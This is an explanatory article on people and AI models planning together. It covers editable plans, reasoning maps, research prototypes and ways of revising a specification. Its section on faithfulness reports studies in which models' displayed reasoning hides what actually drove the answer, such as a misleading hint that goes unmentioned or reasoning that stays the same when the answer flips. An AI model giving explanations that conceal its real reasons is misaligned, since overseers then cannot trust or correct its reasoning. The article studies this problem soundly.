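# Planning with an AI: how people revise a model's plan, its constraints and its risk tolerance

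## What it means for a person and an AI to plan together

When a person and an AI plan together, a language model drafts a plan and gives its reasons, the person changes the conditions the plan has to meet, and the model plans again. They repeat this until the person approves a plan or abandons the task. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own. It can turn a request in ordinary words into a list of steps and, with the right tools, carry them out. The model can produce a complete plan quickly and keep track of many details, while the person has the goal and a good deal of knowledge and taste that nobody wrote down.

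"Co-reasoning" is one name for this loop, but the term isn't settled. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) uses it for software that checks students' mathematical proofs. The student writes a proof, the software translates it into a formal language that a computer can verify, and the student revises after reading the feedback. The person drafts and the machine criticises, whereas with plans the roles are reversed. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses its title phrase for a design in which users edit the intermediate considerations that a model generates before its answer. For plans the usual term is "co-planning". *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), which describes a Microsoft research prototype, calls it the common name for a person and an agent working out a plan before the agent acts. Other researchers also use it for changes during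 the work. Older papers use the term "mixed-initiative planning".

### An example and the basic terms

Suppose a firm must get its equipment to a trade fair, and a late arrival would cost it $40,000. The firm has three plans to choose from.

| Plan | How the equipment gets there | Cost | Chance of being late |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Road freight | $4,000 | 10% |
| B | Air freight | $7,000 | 2% |
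| C | Road freight, plus a reserved local rental | $5,200 | 4% |

For plan C, "late" means that neither the truck nor the rental has put equipment on the stand in time.

A plan is an ordered or branching set of steps for reaching a goal. Plan C branches because someone collects the rental only if the truck has not arrived by the evening before. The specification is the full set of conditions that the firm asks a plan to meet. Some of these are hard constraints, which no acceptable plan may break. If the finance department caps spending at $6,000, plan B is ruled out, no matter how punctual the airline is. Others are preferences, which a person would give up for enough of something else. The manager in charge likes the firm's usual haulier, for example, but would switch to save $500. Choosing C over A is a trade-off, in which the firm pays $1,200 more to cut the chance of lateness from 10%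 to 4%. Risk tolerance is the likelihood or size of a bad outcome that a person will accept for a given benefit. A manager who will accept at most a 5% chance of lateness has ruled out plan A, even if she has told no one. Re-planning means producing a new plan after the specification or the situation has changed.

The word "agent" is harder to define. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition, even among the companies that sell agents. OpenAI's definition emphasizes independence in accomplishing a user's tasks, while Anthropic's emphasizes the language model's control over its own process and its use of tools. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent as software that contains one or more AI models and operates and takes actions in some environment, which is enough for this discussion. A language-model agent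 can book the truck, while a model without tools can only describe the booking.

### The loop, step by step

Planning together starts with a request, in which the person decides the goal and states whatever conditions come to mind, which is rarely all of them. The trade-fair manager might type only that the equipment has to be in the hall by Monday and that she would like to keep the cost down. Some systems check the request before they plan. In Magentic-UI, a lead agent first assesses whether the task is clear and asks the user a question if it isn't.

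The model then drafts a plan, choosing the steps, their order, and what to assume where the request left a gap. It returns plan A, on the grounds that road freight is the cheapest option and arrives in time nine times out of ten. This assumes that one failure in ten is acceptable, which nobody told the model. The draft is still useful, partly because the manager can see what is wrong with it. Ferguson, Allen and Miller (1996) made this argument in *TRAINS-95*, about an early planning assistant. They thought it more efficient for collaborators to propose a concrete solution early and criticise it than to stay abstract for as long as possible. They called the early solution a "straw plan", after the straw man that committees often start with.

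Then the person revises. She may change the goal, add a hard constraint, state a preference, set a limit on risk or alter a step directly, and the plan must respect her decisions. The manager replies that she can accept at most a 5% chance of being late. Without this step there is no joint planning, and it has to come after a draft because people can't list all their conditions beforehand. Behnke, Leichtmann and colleagues (2017), in *Help me make a dinner! Challenges when assisting humans in action planning*, point out that some preferences only surface during planning, and that a person's preferences may contradict one another. In one of the dialogues that Ferguson and colleagues recorded, for example, a user was routing trains across a map. The system warned that bad weather at Toledo would add five hours, and the user kept the route. A few turns later it warned of delays from construction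 at Cincinnati, and the user sent the train another way. The user gave no reason for responding differently to two similar warnings, and a questionnaire at the start would not have caught the difference.

When the specification changes, the model again chooses how to meet it. Under a 5% limit, plans B and C both qualify, and the model selects C because it is cheaper. How much of the old plan to keep after such a change is a design question known as plan stability.

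The person decides whether to approve the plan. In Magentic-UI, nothing in the plan runs until the user presses a button or types "accept". Approval also sets the scope, which is what the person has authorised the model to do. By accepting plan C, the manager allows the model to book a truck and reserve a rental, but not to switch to air freight at $7,000 if the truck company is slow to reply.

Execution comes last, and the agent and the manager can share responsibility for it. The agent makes the bookings and the manager signs the rental contract. If the haulier cancels, the process returns to re-planning.

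Planning together takes time before the work begins. Mozannar and colleagues argue that this is worthwhile because an agent may work for minutes or hours, so clearing up a misunderstanding beforehand is much easier than repairing the result. They also expect gains when the request is clear but the person knows something about how to carry it out. For example, a sensible agent would look for a laptop charger on Amazon, but the buyer may know that only the manufacturer's site officially sells it. They present these benefits as hypotheses, and the design does not guarantee them.

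### What it resembles

Approving or rejecting a finished plan gives the model less information than planning together does, though the two look much the same on a screen. If the manager can only say no to plan A, the model learns that something is wrong with it, but not that 10% is too high. Its next draft might use a cheaper haulier with a worse record. Saying "at most 5%" rules out every plan above that limit, including ones the model has not yet drafted.

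Feng and colleagues separate these cases by the user's role, and describe five in order of increasing agent autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. Feng and colleagues illustrate all five roles with the same imaginary agent and the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. The collaborator edits the agent's plan directly and takes some of the steps. The consultant can't edit the plan but says what should change, for instance that data analysis should wait until she has seen the research questions, and the agent regenerates it. The approver sees the plan for information only, and the agent comes to her for passwords and sign-offs. Joint planning covers the collaborator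 and the consultant but not the approver.

Asking a chatbot for advice also differs from planning with it, because the person's decision never returns to the model. The manager asks whether road or air is safer, reads the answer and makes her own arrangements, so the model has nothing to re-plan. But if she types into the same chat window that she can't risk more than 5% and wants the plan redone, she is planning with the model.

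In full automation, the model plans and acts without a person changing the plan or the actions. The manager sends her request and receives a confirmation for plan A. The clearest case is the user Feng and colleagues call an observer, who can read the activity log but whose only control is an emergency off-switch. In their account, the developer chooses how autonomous an agent is, and even a very capable agent can consult its user before each action. They also grant that a user's involvement can make the result worse, for example when the material is too complex for her to follow, so the definition of joint planning shouldn't be read as a recommendation of it.

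### Two borderline cases

A person who accepts a model's plan without changing it may still have planned with the model. One manager reads plan C, checks it against what she cares about, finds nothing to change and clicks "accept". Another accepts it without reading, which is the kind of "meaningless rubber stamping" that Feng and colleagues ask how designers can avoid. The record shows the same click for both, but they would respond differently to a bad plan. If both had a 5% limit in mind and were given plan A, the first would send it back, while the second would accept a one-in-ten chance of losing $40,000. It seems right to count the first as joint planning that ended after one pass, and the second as approval only. Usage data alone therefore can't show how often people plan with an AI, because it doesn't record whether users checked the plan before accepting it.

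The opposite case is a person who deletes the model's draft, writes every step herself, and presses "go". Whether this is still joint planning depends on what the model does next. The planner in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats comments and manual edits differently. When a user comments on the plan in words, the language model generates a new version. When she adds, deletes or rewords a step by hand, the software applies the edit exactly and doesn't call the model. If she rewrites everything by hand, the model therefore does no re-planning. She has planned alone and the model only executes, which makes her close to what Feng and colleagues call an operator, a user who does the long-term planning herself.

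She and the model would be planning together if the model worked out that her new pick-up time leaves no room for customs and rearranged the steps around it. Allen and Ferguson wrote in *Human-Machine Collaborative Planning* that a collaborative system must be able to build plans under human direction that it could not have produced itself, and to validate them. So a person can write most of a plan and still be planning with the machine, as long as it checks or completes what she wrote.

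### Where the idea came from

The loop is older than language models. In the 1990s a group at the University of Rochester built TRAINS-95, which helped a user route trains between North American cities by speech, typing and a map. Ferguson and colleagues called it mixed-initiative because the person and the system took part in the dialogue roughly as equals and each could do what it did best. Their cycle had four steps: pick a goal to work on, gather constraints, produce a solution as soon as possible, then criticise, correct or accept it, with any criticism leading back to the constraints. They deliberately weakened the route planner so that users would have to step in. After a two-minute training video, sixteen undergraduates completed the task in 73 of 80 sessions, though the task was very simple. Their analysis of an hour of recorded talk between two people solving such problems may matter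 more. Only 23% of the utterances added or refined actions in the plan, while 25% evaluated or compared options, and much of the rest established facts or checked that the two understood each other.

Allen and Ferguson applied the idea to evacuating a fictional island ahead of a hurricane. The user gave objectives, constraints and sometimes parts of a solution, and the system responded with a revised plan. The two built the plan a bit at a time, unlike planners that take a list of constraints and return a finished plan. Untrained users had a good chance of producing a useful plan, but they were generally no faster than with another person who had the same information. Allen and Ferguson thought that a person with the system could beat two people within five years.

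In the late 1990s, user interface researchers were arguing over whether to build software that acts for users or better tools for users to operate themselves. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) proposed twelve principles for combining the two. Several could still serve as a specification for an agent: resolve important uncertainties by asking, limit the harm from wrong guesses, do less but do it correctly when unsure, and let the user refine the result. His test system, LookOut, read an e-mail, estimated the probability that its reader wanted to schedule something, and then either did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar. A small calculation shows when acting is better than doing nothing. Let *B* be how much better off the user is if the system acts when she wants it to, and *L* how much worse off she is if it acts when she doesn't. Acting and doing nothing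 have equal expected value when the probability that she wants the action is *L* / (*L* + *B*). If an unwanted action does four times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the system should act only when that probability is above 80%.

Work of this kind continued with *Neptune* (Berry, Bulka and colleagues, 2008), which describes a system in which user, planner and scheduler refine a solution together until it is acceptable. But in 2017, Behnke and colleagues observed that developers had made each mixed-initiative planner for a single application and that no general framework existed. Even a simple planner took a lot of work to build. TRAINS-95, for example, needed a lexicon of 1,700 words and 275 grammar rules to talk about trains. Allen and Ferguson reported that a major cause of failure was their system's inability to identify a goal that the user had implied but never stated.

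Language models removed much of that labour, which is probably the main reason for the revival. They accept a request in ordinary language, often fill in the unstated goal, and can draft a plan in a field for which nobody has written a planner. *Cocoa* (Feng, August and colleagues, 2024) presents an editor for plans that a researcher and an agent share as a new form of mixed-initiative interaction, and cites Horvitz. But a language model's plan, as He and colleagues note, may miss constraints particular to the field or include false information, whereas the Rochester planner worked from a hand-built model of actions and their effects and checked its plans for consistency. Mozannar and colleagues argued for human involvement partly because agents fall short of people at most tasks, and that reason weakens as models improve. A better model would estimate the chance of a late truck more accurately,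 but it would still have to get the 5% limit from the trade-fair manager.

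## What the model shows: editable plans and reasoning maps

A person can revise only what she can see or guess, so how a model presents its work determines much of what she can change. A plan lists what the agent will do. In the trade-fair manager's plan C, the agent books a truck, reserves a rental, checks on the evening before the fair whether the truck has arrived, and collects the rental if it hasn't. A reasoning map shows the assumptions, options and inferences behind those steps. Here it might include an estimate that the truck is late 10% of the time, a guess that the rental falls through in 40% of those cases, and the conclusion that the stand stays empty 4% of the time (0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04).

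Suppose the manager has dealt with this rental firm before and thinks 40% is too optimistic. She can't correct the number in the plan, because it isn't there. She can change it in the map, but she may not realise from the map that somebody has to be in the hall that evening to look for the truck, a job she might prefer to do herself. Designers have mostly built tools for working on either the steps or the reasoning. Feng and colleagues write that their shared plan editor, Cocoa, is for dividing up the steps of a task, not for revealing the model's hidden reasoning at each step.

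### Lists, trees and graphs

Plans and reasoning maps come in the same few forms, and the form affects which edits are easy.

| Form | What a person can easily change | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Step list | The wording, order or presence of a single step | Which steps depend on which |
| Nested list | The same, and a whole group of steps at once | Links between steps in different groups |
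| Tree | A branch, together with everything under it | The second link of a step that depends on two branches |
| Graph | A single link, or what passes along it | No links, but a large graph is hard to take in |

A list of plan C's four steps doesn't show that the truck booking and the rental reservation are independent. If the manager deletes the reservation, she has to work out that the last step no longer makes sense. A nested list could put the reservation and the collection under a heading such as "backup", so that she could delete both together.

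A nested list is a tree, since each item sits under exactly one other. Collecting the rental depends on both the reservation and the evening check, but in a tree it can go under only one of them. A graph can have an arrow from each. For a plan of four steps, the graph is probably not worth the trouble.

### A plan that people edit while it runs

Cocoa shows the plan as a list of steps in the document where a researcher already keeps her notes. She highlights a question, and the agent reads the document and proposes several plans. The plan she picks becomes a bulleted list that she can edit like any other, with a toggle that assigns each step to the agent or to her. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a fictional researcher gives the agent the paper searches, which are laborious but low-risk, and chooses the starting papers herself. If an edit makes the later steps incoherent, Cocoa replaces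 them.

The researcher uses the same list to run the plan. The design borrows from computational notebooks, in which data scientists run code one block at a time and look at each result before going on. The researcher can run the whole plan or a single step, and the agent stops when it reaches a step assigned to her. She can edit the output of a finished step, for example by adding or removing papers, before the next step uses it. Planning and execution therefore alternate. One participant reran a paper search to cover preferred venues, and this led to changes in the rest of the plan. People often worked out what they wanted to explore only after seeing partial results.

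Feng and colleagues compared Cocoa with an ordinary chat window in a lab study of 16 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers in late 2024. Both versions ran the same agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with the same literature search tools, and participants worked on open questions from their own projects. On a five-point scale, the median rating for how easily they could steer the system was 4 for Cocoa and 3 for chat (p = 0.005), and nobody rated chat higher. Both had a median of 3.5 for general usefulness. Chat had the higher median for ease of use, 4.5 against 4, but the difference was not significant. Feng and colleagues conclude that the extra control did not make the system harder to use. A study of 16 people can easily miss a moderate difference, though, so it's safer to say that they found no sign of a large one.

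The chat version did not show an editable plan, so the advantage in steering could come from the editable plan, the editable outputs, or moving between the two. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a version with an editable plan before execution would also have been a strong comparison. Participants spent 34% of the session reading outputs with Cocoa, compared with 54% with chat, and used some of the difference to change outputs or do steps themselves. Of the agent's 86 steps, they edited 28 and reassigned 15.

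Who took which steps depended on the setting. In interviews before Cocoa was designed, nine doctoral students wanted to keep higher-level reasoning and synthesis for themselves. In the lab, most participants handed every step to the agent, including those Cocoa had assigned to the participants by default. Some were curious about what the agent would do, and one said there wasn't time to work any other way. Seven of the 16 lab participants later used Cocoa for a week on their own projects and kept more of the work, including strategic decisions, experiments, close reading and the core research idea. A short lab session probably understates how much people want to do themselves, though the seven volunteered for a second study and so may like Cocoa more than most people would.

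During the week, participants also ran into problems that the list didn't cover. One participant couldn't tell whether the agent used other plans in the document when it wrote a new one. It did, but nothing on the screen showed this. Others regretted that Cocoa threw away the steps it replaced, because the old outputs were still useful.

### Comments, hand edits and the risk of each

He and colleagues show the plan as a graph in their prototype, AMBIPOM, which coordinates four agents that handle code, mathematics, web search and common-sense questions. Each node is a card that lists a task, the agent that will do it, and its named inputs and outputs. Arrows carry the outputs of one node to the next. For example, a plan to find the average tuition at leading universities might have one node that fetches the list of universities, several that look up the fees, and one that calculates the average.

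They sort edits by mode, scope and level. Mode separates the user's hand edits (structural) from her comments in words (semantic). Scope is whether a comment applies to the whole plan or to nodes she has selected. Level separates single changes, such as deleting an arrow, from compound ones, such as merging several nodes or splitting one in two. She can merge and split nodes by hand, or ask the model to propose the operation, which the software then applies. When she comments on selected nodes, the model receives only those nodes and their connections to the rest. This protects the remainder of the plan from unwanted changes, but the model revises those nodes without seeing the whole plan.

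In the user study, 13 volunteers from one research lab revised plans for eight questions. The starting plans had different kinds of faults. Participants used the full version of AMBIPOM for four questions and, for the other four, a reduced version that allowed only comments on the whole plan and single hand edits. They produced slightly better plans with the reduced version, although He and colleagues had expected the opposite. The full version's extra tools did save effort, since merging and splitting were less tiring than the equivalent series of small edits, and comments on selected nodes reduced the number of turns. However, those comments were harder to use well because users had to select the right nodes and phrase a request that fitted them.

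Participants mixed the methods, usually starting with a comment for the broad change and finishing by hand. Hand edits were slow but did exactly what the user intended. Commenting on the whole plan was quick, but participants compared it to "rolling a dice" because the model might change parts that were fine. Their preferred compromise was merging and splitting with the model's help.

Of 178 comments, 169 told the model what to do, and the other nine described what was wrong and left the model to fix it. So these participants mostly rewrote the plan and seldom stated a condition it had to meet. This may be largely because each question had a correct answer, so they had no budget, preference or risk limit to state. A manager who wants at most a 5% chance of being late, by contrast, may not know which step to change.

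Commercial agents mostly rely on chat. He and colleagues report that users of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and Gemini Deep Research, Google's tool for compiling research reports, read the plan in a conversation and ask for changes in words. Feng and colleagues add that Deep Research can then write a new plan, and that Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, lets people take control and do a task by hand. In AMBIPOM's terms, asking for a new plan in chat is a semantic edit with global scope, which He's participants found easy but risky. Both teams were promoting alternatives and neither tested these products, so their descriptions are better evidence of a common design than of what any one product offers now.

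### Making a chain of thought editable

Reasoning maps are usually made from the model's chain of thought, the text it generates on the way to an answer. Reasoning models are trained to generate this text at length and can produce pages of it. Of the 16 people who tested Pang and colleagues' prototype, Hippo, nine rarely looked at such text in their ordinary use of chatbots and two never did.

Hippo turns a model's reasoning into a tree. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, produces the reasoning, and GPT-4o divides it into topics and subtopics. GPT-4o also flags nodes where the user probably has information that the model lacks, and Hippo pauses at these nodes to ask the user about them. For a question about where to travel in spring, for example, one passage of reasoning concerned the user's budget. The user can answer or skip Hippo's question, and can edit, add, delete or regenerate any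 node. Hippo then replaces the original reasoning with the edited text, and DeepSeek-R1 writes an answer from it. When the user points at a sentence of the answer, Hippo highlights the matching nodes.

Pang and colleagues compared Hippo with the same kind of reasoning shown as plain text. This is a closer comparison than Cocoa's, because people could edit both versions, which differed mainly in layout and in the questions. Participants worked on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to step in when ageing parents are mismanaging their money. On seven-point scales, the mean rating for control over the reasoning was 5.75 with Hippo against 4.19 with plain text (p = 0.003), and the mean rating for making sense of the topics was 6.44 against 5.19 (p = 0.004). Participants also felt more aware of the model's assumptions and more confident in their decisions with Hippo. Satisfaction with the answer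 didn't differ significantly. A strict correction for the nine ratings would leave only the results for control and making sense of the topics significant.

People rarely edited a node unless Hippo asked them something. One participant said of the plain-text version, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." So the questions may have mattered as much as the tree. But good questions are hard to design. An early version that stopped at every node demanded too much attention, and one participant took frequent requests for confirmation as a sign that the model wasn't very good. When a neuroscientist tried Hippo on his own research, it paused where the reasoning expressed uncertainty about how the brain reactivates memories. He was using the model to learn about this subject and didn't want to supply the answer himself.

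Other designers divide the reasoning by function. *Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026) uses eight elements from the teaching of critical thinking, including purpose, assumptions, inferences and implications. The system displays the model's reasoning under these headings, lets users edit it, and attaches passages from their documents that support or contradict each claim. Thirteen participants made two decisions, one with this system and one with ChatGPT 5 Pro in its usual chat window. Raters who didn't know which tool a participant had used gave higher marks to the written justifications produced with Criticality.

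Dasgupta, Battula and colleagues (2026), in *Rationalize*, start from the same eight elements and propose that people attach feedback to a specific element. The trade-fair manager, for instance, would mark the assumption about the rental firm as wrong. They also argue that the elements people need depend on the task. Someone exploring a new question mostly needs to settle its purpose, while someone judging a finished proposal needs to see its assumptions and consequences. They do not test the framework in an experiment.

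The simplest design has no special display. *Co-CoT* (Yoo, 2025) presents a prompt that tells a chatbot to number its reasoning steps, ask whether the user wants to change any, recalculate the steps that depend on a change, and hold back its answer until the user approves. The design works only if the model follows these instructions. The paper's one worked example, about treating minority dialects fairly, ends with a revised step and no final answer, so it can't show whether an answer would have followed from the edits.

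### Who made the corrections in Vis-CoT

In *Vis-CoT*, Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues (2025) reported that accuracy rose by up to 24 percentage points with an editable map of the model's reasoning. Their system draws the chain of thought of Llama-2-70B-Chat, an older open model, as a graph in which each step is a node. A user can flag a node as wrong, prune it along with every step that follows from it, or graft on a step of her own, from which the model continues.

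The main example is a school math problem. A farmer has 15 cows and 23 chickens, sells 6 cows and buys 8 chickens, and the question is how many legs are on the farm. The model correctly counted 36 legs for the cows and 62 for the chickens, which makes 98, but then added two for the farmer and answered 100. The user recognized the mistake and pruned the step about the farmer, which also removed the final sum and left 98 as the answer. The model did nothing after the correction, so the new answer was an earlier line of its own work.

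Pather and colleagues also credit people with the other corrections, and say that users added steps from their own knowledge. The 24-point gain, from 68% to 92%, was on 100 planning tasks, such as scheduling a conference. In the 68% version, people could read the reasoning but not edit it, and could only accept the answer or ask for a completely new one. The comparison doesn't separate the map's contribution from the person's, because no group solved the problems alone or typed corrections into a plain chat. The participants had backgrounds in computer science or related fields, and many could presumably have counted the farmer's animals without help.

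The study is also poorly reported. Pather and colleagues recruited 24 people across all groups and don't say how many tasks each one did. They say they used the official test split of GSM8K, more than 1,300 school mathematics problems. At their reported average of 285 seconds per task for Vis-CoT, going through the split once would take over 100 hours of participants' time. They may have used a sample, but they don't mention one. Their bibliography also gives wrong authors for well-known papers, including the one that introduced Tree of Thoughts, a method for exploring several lines of reasoning. At most, the result suggests that people can repair a weak model's mistakes on problems they understand.

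For an ordinary chain of thought, Vis-CoT links each step only to the next, so its graph is a straight line. In the farmer problem, a user who pruned a mistake in the number of cows would also lose the chicken calculation, merely because it came later. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) defines a graph in which each step has links from the smallest set of earlier steps that, together with the question, are enough to derive it. The total of 98 would have links from the 36 and the 62, while the 36 would have none from the chickens. A user could then prune the cows and keep the chicken calculation.

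### Whether the map drives the answer

Even a correctly drawn graph of this kind shows only how the written steps support one another. The model may have reached its answer some other way. If so, the trade-fair manager could correct a node in the graph and find that the recommendation doesn't change, or that it changes for reasons she can't see.

Researchers call displayed reasoning "faithful" when it actually leads to the answer. For reasoning to be faithful, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) requires the steps to be correct as a procedure and to have a causal connection to the answer. One way to test the second condition is to alter a step and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

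A model that uses its displayed reasoning properly will change its recommendation when an edit changes which plan is the cheapest within the manager's risk limit, and not otherwise. If she raises the rental's failure rate from 40% to 60%, the chance of an empty stand becomes 6%, which is over her 5% limit, so the recommendation should switch to plan B, air freight at $7,000. If she instead leaves the failure rate at 40% and raises the rental's price from $1,200 to $1,300, plan C costs $5,300 and is still the cheapest plan within the limit, so the recommendation should stay the same.

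Simpler versions of the test miss this. *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (2026) counts a step as faithful if altering it changes the final answer, and scores reasoning by the fraction of steps that pass. By that rule, the price of the rental would count as unfaithful, even though the model accounted for it as it should. The rule would also pass a model that reacted to the 60% by recommending plan A.

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which the model writes its reasoning as a graph that a computer can run. The model also states its own answer, and the test checks whether it matches the result of running the graph. The test then changes part of the graph and checks whether the model's new answer matches the new result. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, made the model's answers follow such changes more reliably than training on examples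 alone did, but the gap between the accuracy of the graphs and that of the stated answers also widened. The suggested explanation is that a model can build a well-formed graph and still take its answer from a separate, memorised route.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2's ordinary written reasoning on 100 examples of judging whether a text is positive or negative, and found that only about 14% of the displayed steps were necessary to the answer. Asking the model to explain why each step was necessary raised this to about 15%, while the average number of steps rose from 12.3 to 17.6. The result may overstate the problem, because judging sentiment is easy and, if several steps each support the same conclusion, the model can lose one without changing its answer. Still, it suggests that asking for more justification mainly produces more text, so a manager who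 asks for a longer map of the model's reasoning may not get a more accurate one.

Some evidence avoids this objection. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure in which researchers add a misleading hint to a question. The model changes its answer to match the hint, but its written reasoning stays almost the same and never mentions the hint. In the manager's case, the hint could be a remark in her request that the firm normally sends everything by road. The model might then recommend plan A with a map full of sensible points about cost, and she could check every node without learning that her remark had decided the recommendation.

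*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined 71 cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The reasoning in these pairs was 96% as similar as in pairs where the model gave the same answer twice. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning reliably changed along with its answer, though some of the others had only a few cases. Similarity of wording is a rough measure, since one "not" can reverse a paragraph's meaning. Still, a person comparing two such explanations would have trouble telling why the model had changed its answer.

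None of these experiments involved planning with a person, and the answer may depend more on the text in tasks that need many steps. Some model designs would leave no text to edit. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* describes models that reason in internal numerical states, and reports that its researchers cannot manipulate this reasoning.

A reasoning map can be useful even if it is unfaithful. Hippo feeds the edited reasoning back to the model, so a correction can affect the next answer even if the original text had little to do with the first one. When one participant described a friend's habit of gaslighting, the answer took this into account, but typing the same fact into an ordinary chat might have had the same effect. Pang and colleagues say they did not systematically analyse how the model behaved after feedback, and that Hippo links nodes to the answer by similarity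 of meaning, not by cause. The result for Criticality depends even less on faithfulness, because a list of assumptions can help a person think whether or not the model used them, and the raters were judging the person's justification.

The situation is better for plans, because the agent carries out the steps it shows. If a researcher deletes a search in Cocoa before running the plan, the agent skips that search. In AMBIPOM, each node's output passes along the arrows to the next, so the graph shows the actual steps that lead to the result. What happens inside a step can still be unclear.

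This suggests moving the decisive parts of the reasoning out of the map and into the plan wherever possible. AMBIPOM already does this for mathematics by instructing its planner to describe each mathematical step using only named variables and to put the numbers in separate input fields. In such a plan, the manager could change the rental's failure rate from 40% to 60%, run the step again and get 6%, though she would still have to ask where the model got the 40%.

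## Revising constraints and preferences

The trade-fair manager can correct a wrong number in a plan once she finds it. Her conditions are harder to correct, because she may not know they are wrong. Suppose she first asks for a plan that costs at most $5,000. Only plan A qualifies, which uses road freight, costs $4,000 and arrives late 10% of the time. A model that does exactly what she asked will never show her plan C, which costs $5,200 and arrives late 4% of the time, though she would probably have chosen it.

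### Why a first request is a poor specification

People tend to state what they want as separate cut-offs, such as a maximum price and a minimum rating. An option that misses one cut-off is rejected, however good it is in other ways. Einhorn (1970) called decision rules of this kind noncompensatory. When people see whole options, they are more flexible and will often accept a low rating if the price is low enough. The classic account of these trade-offs is Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), in which the analyst identifies them by asking people to compare specific alternatives.

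*Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2011) gives a typical question for someone looking for a flat: all else being equal, is it better to have 30 square metres an hour from the city centre or 20 square metres five minutes away? Enough answers produce a precise model of what the person wants, but the questions are hard to answer, and even professionals give incomplete and inconsistent answers. The method suits people who already know what is available, who are also the people who need the least help.

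Interviews with travellers show the same difficulty. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, talked to eight frequent travellers in the summer of 2024 and to nine professional travel agents. One traveller had a sense of the kind of hotel she liked but found it too abstract to turn into keywords or filters, so she preferred to browse. While planning a trip to Japan, she saw a picture of red maple leaves and started looking for places where the autumn colour would still be visible on her dates. A mother looking for child-friendly restaurants discovered what she meant by "child-friendly" when she read a review calling one the noisiest the reviewer had ever visited.

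Clients often ignored the travel agents' intake forms or left them half empty. One agent learned more by asking about the best moment of an earlier trip. When a client described a meal in Paris, the agent concluded that food mattered to them. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) argues similarly that many requests to chatbots are vague because the user hasn't formed an intention yet and needs to see some results first. Its researchers trained a model to offer options while the user is unsure and to narrow them down later. In a study, 75 participants found these conversations more satisfying and efficient than the alternatives.

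Designers of product-search tools had reached a similar conclusion long before chatbots, and called their method "example-critiquing". The tool shows a few options, the user says what is wrong with them, and the tool searches again. In an example from Viappiani and colleagues, a student asks for the lowest rent. She would also like an unfurnished place within ten minutes of the university, but doesn't say so. The tool shows a furnished room for 400 francs. She objects to the furniture, and it shows an unfurnished flat for 600 francs that is 14 minutes away. She asks for something closer and gets a flat seven minutes away for 800 francs. She says this is too expensive, and the tool returns to the 600-franc flat.

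If the tool discards her earlier criticisms, she can repeat this cycle forever. If it keeps them all, it finds the option she would like best, an unfurnished studio for 600 francs, five minutes away. A chat with a planning model can fail in the same way when the model responds only to the latest message, so each revision has to be saved in a persistent specification.

Asking too early can also do harm. Suppose the tool begins by asking whether the student wants a room, a studio or a flat. She doesn't care, but she guesses that flats are more often unfurnished and says "flat", which rules out the studio. Keeney called such conditions "means objectives", things people ask for because they expect them to bring what they want. If the trade-fair manager asked for air freight because she wanted punctuality, she would be stating a means objective, and she would never see plan C.

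Showing only the closest matches isn't enough either. Someone who asks for a cheap laptop with a long battery life will see a row of three-kilogram machines and may never think to say that she wants a lighter one. Viappiani and colleagues therefore added "suggestions", options that would appeal to a user who had a preference she hadn't mentioned. In a supervised study with 40 people, suggestions raised accuracy by up to 78% for about the same effort. The researchers counted a choice as accurate if the participant still wanted it after looking through every option in detail. This check works for a catalogue, but a week of travel has too many possible plans to look through.

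### Search space, acceptable plans and trade-offs

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, offer a way to measure how well a specification fits a person. The search space is the set of plans the specification allows, and the acceptable plans are the ones the person would take. Precision is the share of the search space that is acceptable, and recall is the share of the acceptable plans that the search space contains. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low whenever either is low.

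A fourth plan in the trade-fair example, plan D, uses a more expensive haulier, costs $5,100 and is late 9% of the time. Suppose the manager now weighs money against risk instead of setting a fixed 5% limit on lateness. Being late costs $40,000, so each percentage point of risk adds $400 to a plan's average cost. Including this, plan A costs $8,000, plan C $6,800 and plan D $8,700. Plan B comes to $7,800, but its price before lateness is above the $6,000 limit that the finance department sets for any plan. Zhang and colleagues assume that a person accepts no plan worse than the best one her original request allows, give or take a small tolerance. For the manager this is plan A, so she would accept A and C.

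| Specification | Plans admitted | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most $5,000 | A | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| At most $5,500 | A, C, D | 67% | 100% | 80% |
| No conditions | A, B, C, D | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| At most $5,000, or at most $5,500 if the chance of lateness is at most 5% | A, C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row has the form "c, or a relaxed c together with d", where c is the original limit of $5,000, the relaxed c is a limit of $5,500, and d is the condition that must hold for the higher limit to apply. Separate cut-offs for price and lateness can't replace this rule, because any price limit that lets in plan C also lets in plan D, and any lateness limit that lets in plan A also lets in D. Plan D is a bad deal, since it costs $1,100 more than A and is late only one percentage point less often.

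Zhang and colleagues refine the measure by giving more weight to plans farther from the borderline. If the manager's tolerance is $200, the borderline is $8,200, so plan A gets a weight of 200 and plan C a weight of 1,400. The recall of her original request then falls from 50% to 12.5% (200 out of 1,600), because the request excludes plan C, the one she would like best.

### How well agents revise a request

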